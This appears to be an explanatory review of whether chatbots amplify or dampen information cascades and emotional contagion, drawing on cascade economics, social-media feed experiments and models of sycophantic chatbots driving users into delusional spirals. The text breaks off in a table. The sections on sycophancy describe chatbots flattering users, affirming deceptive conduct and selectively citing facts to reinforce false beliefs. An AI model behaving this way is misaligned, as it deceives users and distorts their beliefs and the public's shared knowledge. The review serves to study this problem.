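# Does conversational AI amplify or dampen collective cascades of belief and emotion?

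## Cascades, contagion and the places where a chatbot enters them

People take many of their beliefs, and some of their moods, from one another. A rumour, a market panic or a wave of outrage can grow far beyond the event that started it, because everyone who reacts gives other people something to react to. Economists, psychologists and political scientists studied this process for decades before conversational AI existed. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are now part of it. They run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. According to *How AI is changing your mind* (2026), more than a billion people use them as a source of information and guidance.

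It is an open question whether chatbots amplify or dampen the spread of beliefs and feelings. A chatbot amplifies an initial shift if the shift ends up larger or wider than it would have without the AI, and dampens it if the shift ends up smaller or narrower. This baseline matters because people amplify each other's errors on their own. Economics has an exact account of how they do this.

### Information cascades

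*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently showed how careful people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so their choices add no new information. Each person in these models weighs a private clue against what they can infer from earlier choices. After a few people make the same choice, the clue is no longer enough to change the next person's decision, even though nobody is gullible or wants to fit in.

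Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to work or fail, and people decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each person has a private clue, which economists call a signal, that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann follows her clue. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

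If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's clue was favourable and that Bob's probably was, which together outweigh a single unfavourable clue of her own. She therefore adopts whatever her own clue is, so the fourth person learns nothing new from her choice and copies for the same reason she did. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Ann and Bob split, their choices cancel out and Carol is in the same position as Ann was.

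| Ann's clue | Bob's clue | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.49 | correct cascade |
| right | wrong | 0.21 | correct cascade or none, by coin toss |
| wrong | right | 0.21 | wrong cascade or none, by coin toss |
| wrong | wrong | 0.09 | wrong cascade |

After two people, a correct cascade has begun with probability 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, and none with probability 0.21. Where none has begun, the next pair faces the same odds, so the long-run share of correct cascades is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. Ann alone would be right 70% of the time, so a queue of a million people does barely better than its first member, although pooling a hundred of their clues would almost certainly give the right answer. In Banerjee's starker example, 100 diners are choosing between restaurants A and B. General opinion leans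 very slightly towards A, but 99 of the diners have clues that favour B. The one diner whose clue favours A chooses before the others, and all 100 end up in A, the worse restaurant.

Such a cascade is fragile because it in effect rests on two people's clues, however long it runs. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that public information weaker than one private clue can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again. With clues that are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person has a 0.81 chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raises that chance to 0.86, and ten per 1,000 raise it to 0.98. However, noisy information that arrives before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less revealing. Having a slightly better-informed person choose first does similar harm, since everybody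 copies that person and only one clue is revealed. A chatbot could bring fresh evidence into a cascade already under way, or it could be the well-informed first source that everyone consults before thinking.

Real people fit the model imperfectly. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had volunteers guess in turn which of two urns a draw came from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that a crude rule, "follow your own signal", explained people's choices better than the textbook rule for updating probabilities. In *Fragility of information cascades*, participants who had seen five or more identical guesses guessed differently 15% of the time. They also grew more confident in the popular answer as the guesses accumulated, although in theory the copied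 guesses add no evidence. A system that repeats a popular view could therefore strengthen it without giving people any new information.

### Emotional contagion

Emotional contagion is the spread of a feeling from one person to others through what they express. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* quotes the classic definition, according to which people who are face to face "automatically mimic and synchronize" one another's expressions, voices and postures, and so come to feel similar emotions. It was less clear whether text alone could have the same effect.

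Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested emotional contagion on 689,003 Facebook users during one week of January 2012. In one group's News Feed, the page that shows what friends share, Facebook's software hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words. For another group, it hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on a given viewing. For control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers used software to count the emotional words in the users' own posts.

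Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The pattern reversed when the feed contained fewer negative posts. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations and the smallest 0.001. Kramer and his colleagues estimated that, at Facebook's size, even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about totals, but the experiment does not establish a cascade, because it measured only a single step, from what people saw to what they wrote. Word counts are also a rough proxy for feeling. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) came closer to observing transmission between people. It found that rain changed the emotional content of users' own status messages and of messages by their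 friends in other cities where it was not raining.

The Facebook experiment also set off a dispute over consent. Its subjects had agreed only to the company's data policy, and Cornell University's ethics board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. Writing on the journal's behalf, Verma (2014, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*) said that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but that its practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook and the lead author apologized (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019, *Unexpected expectations*). Ferrara and Yang (2015, *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*) gave such ethical concerns as a reason to study contagion on Twitter without altering anyone's feed, although this method provides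 weaker evidence about cause.

### Polarization, sycophancy and loop gain

Political scientists distinguish two ways that beliefs and feelings spreading within groups can drive the groups apart. Ideological polarization is the distance between people's positions on issues, and affective polarization is hostility towards the other political side. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) describe a "feeling thermometer" on which Americans rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because they came to dislike the other party more. Scholars still disagreed about whether ordinary Americans had also moved apart on the issues.

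Iyengar and colleagues note that hostility can grow while ideological divisions shrink. A chatbot that talks two opponents into similar views on taxation may leave them disliking each other as much as before, so a result about one kind of polarization cannot be assumed to hold for the other. Depolarization is a reduction in the distance between people who started on different sides, so a shift of everybody in the same direction does not count.

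Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the evidence. Researchers have measured different things under this name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' conduct in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a problem. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, so that mistakes made from ignorance are excluded. Personal conflicts often have no correct answer to check against, so *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used human replies as the baseline. It found that eleven leading models affirmed users'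 actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception.

For the spread of beliefs, agreement is probably the more important of the two behaviours. A user who mistakes an echo of their own opinion for a second opinion counts the same evidence twice and may act with more confidence, which closes a feedback loop. Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around such a loop multiplies a shift in belief. The shift grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose a rumour moves opinion by one point, people's reactions move it by a further *g* points, the reactions to those reactions by *g*², and so on. For *g* below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*), which is 2 points at a gain of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A chatbot can therefore amplify a cascade several times over without pushing the gain above 1. It can also dampen a cascade while influencing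 everyone who uses it, if it replaces a stronger loop between people.

### Four points of entry

A chatbot can enter the loop through private conversation, help with writing posts, replies in public threads, and training on what users said.

People ask a chatbot privately about a news story, a symptom or a quarrel, then repeat the answer to family, colleagues or followers. Because nobody else sees the exchange, two people who consulted the same system can look like independent sources. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) stresses that most users rely on just a few systems, ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and that an update to these models could move beliefs in one direction across a whole population. The conversation is also a small feedback loop between one person and one chatbot, which can repeat many times in an evening. Its worst outcome is a delusional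 spiral, in which the person grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange.

When a chatbot rephrases a post, it may make it calmer or angrier, and readers pick up the tone of the published version. *How AI is changing your mind* reports experiments at Cornell University indicating that AI writing tools can also influence the opinions of the people who use them.

A chatbot's reply in a public thread reaches everyone reading it at once. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews describes an argument on the platform X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok replied publicly that she had not. Such a reply resembles the public release of information in the cascade model. It can break a run of copying, or start one if the reply is wrong.

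The slowest feedback loop runs through training. Developers train new models partly on people's text and preferences, some of which earlier models have already shaped. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from double counting, in which users treat the model's answer as independent evidence even though it already draws on their own opinions. In their mathematical model, a loop gain above 1 leads to lock-in, where a population converges lastingly on a belief that new evidence no longer changes.

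### Average shift, spread and correlated error

Whether a chatbot amplifies or dampens a cascade at any of these points depends partly on the measure. Participants in the debate often conflate the average shift in belief, the variation in belief between people, and the correlation of their errors, meaning how much they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

If two camps of equal size start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point opinion scale, and a sycophantic chatbot moves each five points outward, to 25 and 75, the distance between them grows from 40 points to 50. The average stays at 50, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect. If a chatbot instead gives everyone the same answer, 60, and draws each person halfway towards it, the camps move from 30 and 70 to 45 and 65. The distance between them halves to 20 points and the average rises to 55, which is more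 accurate only if the truth lies in that direction.

Correlated error is harder to see, because individuals can become more accurate while the group's average becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 people independently estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 20. Most of the errors cancel, so the group's average is typically off by 2. Then they all consult the same chatbot. Their typical error falls to 10, but their estimates now share the chatbot's mistakes, which gives the errors a correlation of 0.5. The variance of an average of *N* estimates is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*], where σ is the typical individual error and ρ is the correlation. Here the variance is 50.5, so the group's average is typically off by about 7, more than three times as much as before, even though the spread between individual estimates has fallen from 20 to about 7.

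Research gives reason to take this trade seriously. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) surveys work showing that language models can raise individual productivity while narrowing the diversity of ideas, in fields from academic writing to visual art. The philosopher Dan Williams welcomes chatbots as a channel for expert opinion but, by Hvylya's account, concedes that experts are often wrong and that convergence might reduce the variety of thought in society. Matthews sees a precedent in American network television, which gave its audience a shared but slanted picture of the world. In 1961, for example, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation.

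Two opposing expectations about chatbots emerged in 2026. Williams and Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, expect a dampening effect, with chatbots drawing people away from extreme positions and towards expert opinion. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect amplification because sycophancy and advertising revenue reward chatbots for confirming what each user already believes, much as engagement-based ranking (ordering a feed by predicted clicks, replies and shares) rewarded outrage. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) doubts that either effect will be large, arguing that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce.

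## Field experiments on social media feeds

Brady and Finkel expect chatbots to repeat the history of the ranked social media feed. Researchers know that history fairly well because they have run large experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a feed. The experiments leave little doubt that ranking changes what people see. Its effect on what they believe is smaller, and whether researchers found one depended partly on their methods.

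### How engagement-based ranking works

For each available post, a model estimates the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, share it or linger on it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. The company had just published its code, and *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports how Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, read the weights. By his reading, a like counted for half as much as a share, a reply for as much as 27 shares, and a reply that the post's author answered for as much as 75 shares.

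Weights like these favour posts that provoke argument. Suppose 10% of readers would like a calm post, 1% would share it and 0.5% would reply. Leaving aside the other predicted actions, its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135, or 0.195. A provocative post that 4% would like, 1% would share and 2% would reply to scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54, or 0.57, so it ranks higher even though fewer than half as many readers would like it.

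In January 2026, X released the code of a successor algorithm based on Grok. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the new system removes hand-written features but still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that any bias is now in the trained model rather than in rules that outsiders can read.

Ranking can raise loop gain because it uses one person's reaction to help decide what the next person sees. When an angry post draws replies, the software shows it to more people, some of whom reply angrily, and their replies also compete for attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured one half of this loop, the effect of what people see on what they post. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a random half of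 them, it hid rude and abusive text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The average toxicity of the text these people saw fell by 73%. Their own posts and comments, which the extension did not filter, became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

In percentage terms, the toxicity people wrote fell 0.34 to 0.41 times as much as the toxicity they saw. If a feed showed toxic posts in exact proportion to what people wrote, the loop gain would be 0.34 to 0.41, and an initial rise in toxicity would end up 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. If ranking doubled the response, so that 10% more toxic writing led to 20% more toxic reading, the gain would double and the final rise would be roughly three to six times the initial one. The doubling is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that small changes in exposure work like the large one in the experiment. Still, when people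 are reacting to one another, a ranking that moderately favors provocative posts could make the final rise much larger.

A browser extension that hid toxic text cut the time people spent on Facebook by 9.2%, and they spent more time on sites where it hid nothing. Maximizing engagement may therefore favor showing toxic text. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining engagement rewards with personalized rankings made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content.

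### What ranking does to the feed

The longest experiment began in 2016, when Twitter introduced machine learning to order its home timeline. The company left a random 1% of users worldwide on the old version, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, to a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. They measured how much more likely users with the ranked timeline were to come across a given set of posts. A ratio of 0% means equally likely, and 100% means twice as likely.

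They applied it to posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking gave the main party of the right a larger boost than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The difference in Germany was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got a smaller boost than moderate ones, which is evidence against the popular idea that ranking favours the extremes. Among American news outlets, however, ranking boosted partisan sources more than centrist ones.

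Users in the 1% group followed people who had ranked timelines and saw what those people shared. Huszár and his colleagues expected this to make the two groups look more alike and their estimates too low. This flaw in the design matters for studying cascades because an effect that spreads from person to person reaches both groups, so comparing them misses part of it.

In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues collected the first ten posts in each of 806 Twitter users' ranked timelines, along with the ten newest posts from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated the posts without being told which timeline each came from. The ranked posts were more partisan than the newest ones and expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents or allies, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest difference was in anger, at 0.47 standard deviations across all posts and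 0.75 across political ones. After reading the ranked posts, users felt somewhat worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

Users rated the engagement-ranked posts only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, and rated the engagement-ranked political posts lower. Milli and her colleagues therefore reordered each user's set of roughly twenty posts by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

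However, the improvement came almost entirely from dropping posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. Asking people what they wanted made the feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The ranking had only twenty posts to choose from. In a variant that favored the less hostile of equally wanted posts, hostile content fell without making the feed more one-sided.

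### Switching the ranking off

A more hostile feed does not necessarily make people more hostile. The largest test of this took place during the 2020 American election, when university researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the ranked one.

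*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports large differences between ranked and chronological feeds. People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, but increased political content by 15% and posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Neither hostility between the parties nor distance on the issues changed significantly. The chronological feed evidently reduced some harmful content and increased other kinds, and some of its effects may have offset one another.

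Two companion experiments made narrower changes. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which made up about half of what the typical Facebook user saw, and had no measurable effect on polarization or belief in false claims. The other comes closest to a test of cascades because it removed all reshared content from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). These users saw less than half as much political news and 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. They knew less about the news by the end, and their political attitudes did not detectably change.

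This is good evidence that removing reshares from one person's feed for three months does little to change that person's politics. It is weaker evidence about how reshares affect a population, since each participant's friends kept reading, reacting to and talking about them. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who set up the project with Meta's researchers, offered other possible reasons for the null results: three months may have been too short, people have other sources of information, and the platforms had been around for a long time before anyone changed the feed.

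### Switching it on

If years of ranked feeds have already affected users, researchers need to study people who have not been using one. This was possible on X in 2023, when users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users, of whom 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey formed two experiments, one in which some chronological users switched to the ranked feed and one in which some ranked users switched to the chronological feed. In both, the comparison group kept the feed it already had.

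| Difference from people who kept their feed, in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

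All four differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had no comparable effect, and a small sample cannot explain this, because the switch-off experiment had about three times as many people as the other.

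Gauthier and his colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. New users of the ranked feed discovered conservative activists there and began to follow them. Following an account is a lasting choice, and it determines what the chronological feed contains. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had used the chronological setting throughout.

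Long-standing users of the ranked feed had already followed accounts they found through it before the experiment began. Turning the ranking off removed its recommendations, but users still followed those accounts. If the accounts caused all of a three-point shift in opinion, an experiment that turned the ranking on would measure three points and one that turned it off would measure zero, even though the feed's users would still differ by three points from people who had never used it. The null results at Meta fit this pattern, since its participants had also used ranked feeds beforehand.

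The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody randomized which accounts people followed, and the two starting groups had chosen their own feeds. People who deliberately choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and his colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in personality. Facebook in 2020 may also have worked differently from X in 2023, whose owner had strong political views.

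Affective polarization did not change. The estimates on a combined measure of partisanship and hostility were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. Ideological polarization may have increased, because Republicans and independents appeared to account for most of the shift to the right while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

X has changed its system repeatedly since then. The overhauls listed in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) include a tenfold increase in the size of part of the ranking model. The tilt in content appears in later work too. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found more political, toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one.

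### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching people between two whole feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only where hostile political posts appeared in the feed. Their browser extension intercepted the ranked feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

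The experiment ran for ten days during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, with the first three days as a baseline. Its 1,256 participants were all Democrats or Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds. For one group, the software pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. For another, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group, whose feed order was unaltered.

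On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility, but both estimates have wide margins of error, with lower ends close to zero. In short surveys inside the feed, participants were about five points less angry, out of 100, when they saw fewer hostile posts and about five points angrier when they saw more. Neither effect on anger was detectable by the day after the experiment, when the changes in warmth were measured.

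Reordering X's feed changed affective polarization, but switching the feed on or off did not. The most likely reason is that removing nine in ten hostile posts is a far larger change than switching between two ordinary feeds. Even that larger change shifted polarization by only two degrees.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the approach for longer, trying five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants for six months around the same election. Some ranked constructive posts higher or toxic ones lower, and others added reliable news, posts that defied political stereotypes or posts likely to interest both parties. Averaged over all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, and an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Support for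 political violence and empathy with opponents did not change significantly, and participants reported slightly worse experiences. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

The effect after six months was no larger than the one Piccardi and his colleagues saw after a week, so there is no sign that it builds up within one person, though it might build up between people. Stray and his colleagues changed the feeds of individuals whose friends, favourite journalists and politicians carried on as before. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because calmer readers would share calmer posts and writers would adapt to what succeeds. None of these experiments has tested that, and simulations provide only tentative evidence. In the simulation reported in *Counterfactual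 assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed for all users lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months.

### What carries over to chatbots

The danger of optimizing for a reaction is the part of this history that applies most directly to chatbots. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is closer to the stated preferences that Milli and her colleagues collected than to a click or an angry reply. The timeline reordered by those preferences may therefore be a better guide to chatbots' faults than one ranked by engagement. It showed less outrage, but it also spared readers criticism of their own side while leaving in criticism of their opponents. A chatbot trained on similar preferences would be polite, agreeable and one-sided, in other words sycophantic, so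 a calm tone is poor evidence that a chatbot dampens cascades.

Gauthier and his colleagues' result also suggests a problem with the obvious way to test chatbots, in which researchers ask regular users to give them up for a few weeks and measure whether their opinions change. If opinions don't change, the chatbot may have had no influence, or its influence may have outlasted its use. Users keep the beliefs they formed, the sources the chatbot recommended and their habits of phrasing questions. Some products also store notes about users, which would shape their conversations when they return. Giving a chatbot to people who have never used one is a better test, although such people are becoming scarce and probably differ from everyone else.

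In a private conversation with a chatbot, the answer gets no likes or replies from other people, and no writer learns from its success to produce more like it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues measured a contagion in which people who read abuse write more of it. In a private conversation, that contagion reaches a second person only if the user repeats what the chatbot wrote. Grok's replies in public threads are the exception, because the feed ranks them like any other post.

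On the other hand, each exchange with a chatbot may have a stronger effect. A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, mostly for a general audience, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for one user and can respond to that user's reasons and objections. A conversation could therefore have a larger effect than the shifts of one or two degrees in the feed experiments.

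## Mathematical models of belief feedback between people and chatbots

Experiments can seldom follow the feedback loop between a person and a chatbot for long, and none has followed it through a whole population and into the training of the next model. Several groups of researchers have therefore modeled these loops with equations. They choose a rule for how each side reacts to the other and calculate where the process ends up. The result depends on the rule, and in several models a single assumption determines whether the AI amplifies or dampens a shift in belief.

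### One person and one chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a long conversation about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of her messages.
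2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence at random, like two of the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of them.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the textbook formula for weighing new evidence.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot's claim in the third step is sycophantic. A sycophantic claim is the one that will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. When the claim is not sycophantic, the chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. Nothing in the model steers the user towards a particular answer. If she voices the opposite opinion in her next message, a sycophantic reply will support that opinion instead.

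A naive user assumes that every reply is a fact picked at random. For each value of π, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often this user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. She almost never did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the replies carry no information about the world and she ends up convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that made random claims also caused delusional spirals, but fewer than the flattering one at every value of π. False claims cause more of these spirals when they agree with the user's opinion, because each one makes her more likely to voice that opinion again.

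One possible remedy is to limit a chatbot to accurate claims through instructions or training. In the simulations, a sycophantic chatbot under this constraint could only choose which of its two facts to report. Spirals became rarer but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1.

Chandra and colleagues report simulated rates, but their parameters are simple enough to work through by hand. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 0.6 and to the false one with probability 0.4. For each reported fact, a naive user therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at 50% confidence in the false answer, twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones raise her confidence to just over 99%.

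When she voices the false belief, a sycophantic reply can support it unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time. The other 64% of such replies mislead her. When she voices the true belief, only 16% do, and of the impartial replies 40% do. If *q* is her confidence in the false belief, her average movement towards it, in steps per message, is

π(0.96*q* − 0.68) − 0.2(1 − π).

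A negative result means that the average message moves her towards the truth. At *q* = 0.5 the result is −0.2 for every value of π, so an undecided user at first learns as fast from the sycophant as from an impartial chatbot. The more she leans towards the false belief, the more often she voices it and the chatbot supports it. The table gives the confidence at which the average message starts to move her towards the false belief, and her chance of becoming 99% sure of it in a conversation of unlimited length. The chances are somewhat lower within 100 rounds. All these figures come from the hand calculation, not the published simulations.

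| Sycophancy rate π | Confidence in the false belief at which the average message begins to strengthen it | Chance of ever reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | never | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | about 92% | 6.4% |
| 1 | about 71% | 15% |

Below a π of about 0.42, messages on average move users towards the truth, however deluded they already are. Spirals still happen because each conversation is a series of chance draws, and some users get a long run of misleading facts. Even an impartial chatbot leads 0.8% of users astray this way. Sycophancy makes such a run harder to recover from. At π = 0.4, the average pull towards the truth is 0.2 steps per message for an undecided user but only about 0.05 for one who is 90% sure of the false answer, so people who drift that far by bad luck tend to stay there.

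Chandra and colleagues found that the general pattern does not depend much on the exact parameters. The turning point, however, does depend on them. If each fact pointed to the truth 80% of the time, both facts would do so 64% of the time, and the average message could never favour the false belief, even at π = 1. If the chatbot could choose from four facts instead of two, all four would point to the truth only 41% of the time, and the turning point would return. A truth constraint therefore protects users best when the evidence is one-sided and scarce. A chatbot that can search the web has plenty of evidence to choose from on almost any disputed question.

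The paper's other remedy is to warn users. An informed user knows how the sycophantic strategy works but not how often the chatbot uses it, so she estimates this frequency, π, from the replies as she forms her opinion. She spirals much less often than a naive user. With a chatbot free to make things up, her risk is significantly raised for π between 0.1 and 0.5 and falls once π reaches 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to recognize. With a chatbot limited to true statements, her risk keeps rising with π and is higher than with one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones. The two remedies thus partly work against each other, although a user with both is still safer than a user with neither.

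The simulated user is vulnerable even though she reasons perfectly from what she is told. Unlike most people, she has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and she never changes the subject. A second source would steadily pull a user towards the truth, and the chatbot could not remove that influence by choosing what to tell her.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include a pull of this general kind. They describe the user's belief by its log-odds, *H*, which is zero when she is undecided and positive when she leans towards the delusion. Left to herself, she drifts back to her usual view. The chatbot pushes her further the way she already leans, with a strength *a* that is the product of how strongly it echoes her and how much she likes being flattered. For a user with no prior leaning, the equation is

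d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*,

where *r* is the rate at which she would switch between the two views on her own. For small *H*, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so the push beats the pull once *a* exceeds 2*r*. Below that threshold any leaning fades. Above it, the slightest leaning grows until she settles into one of two lasting convictions, which at twice the threshold means about 90% confidence in one answer or the other.

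Ghosh and colleagues also consider a chatbot that picks real sources to suit what the user believes. These sources add to the push through her trust in evidence, even if she does not care for flattery and one factor of the product is therefore zero. Selective evidence is thus a separate route to a spiral in two quite different models, and a truth constraint does not block it. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, strong and authentic outside evidence can still reverse a settled delusion.

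### A population that shares one chatbot

The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues extends the loop to *N* − 1 people who all consult the same chatbot. Everybody is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a private observation, which is noisy but correct on average, and also reads the chatbot's estimate, which combines what all of them believed a round earlier. A trust matrix records how much weight each party gives to the stated confidence of each other party. With one chatbot and three people it looks like this:

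| Weight given by | to the chatbot | to person 1 | to person 2 | to person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Person 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
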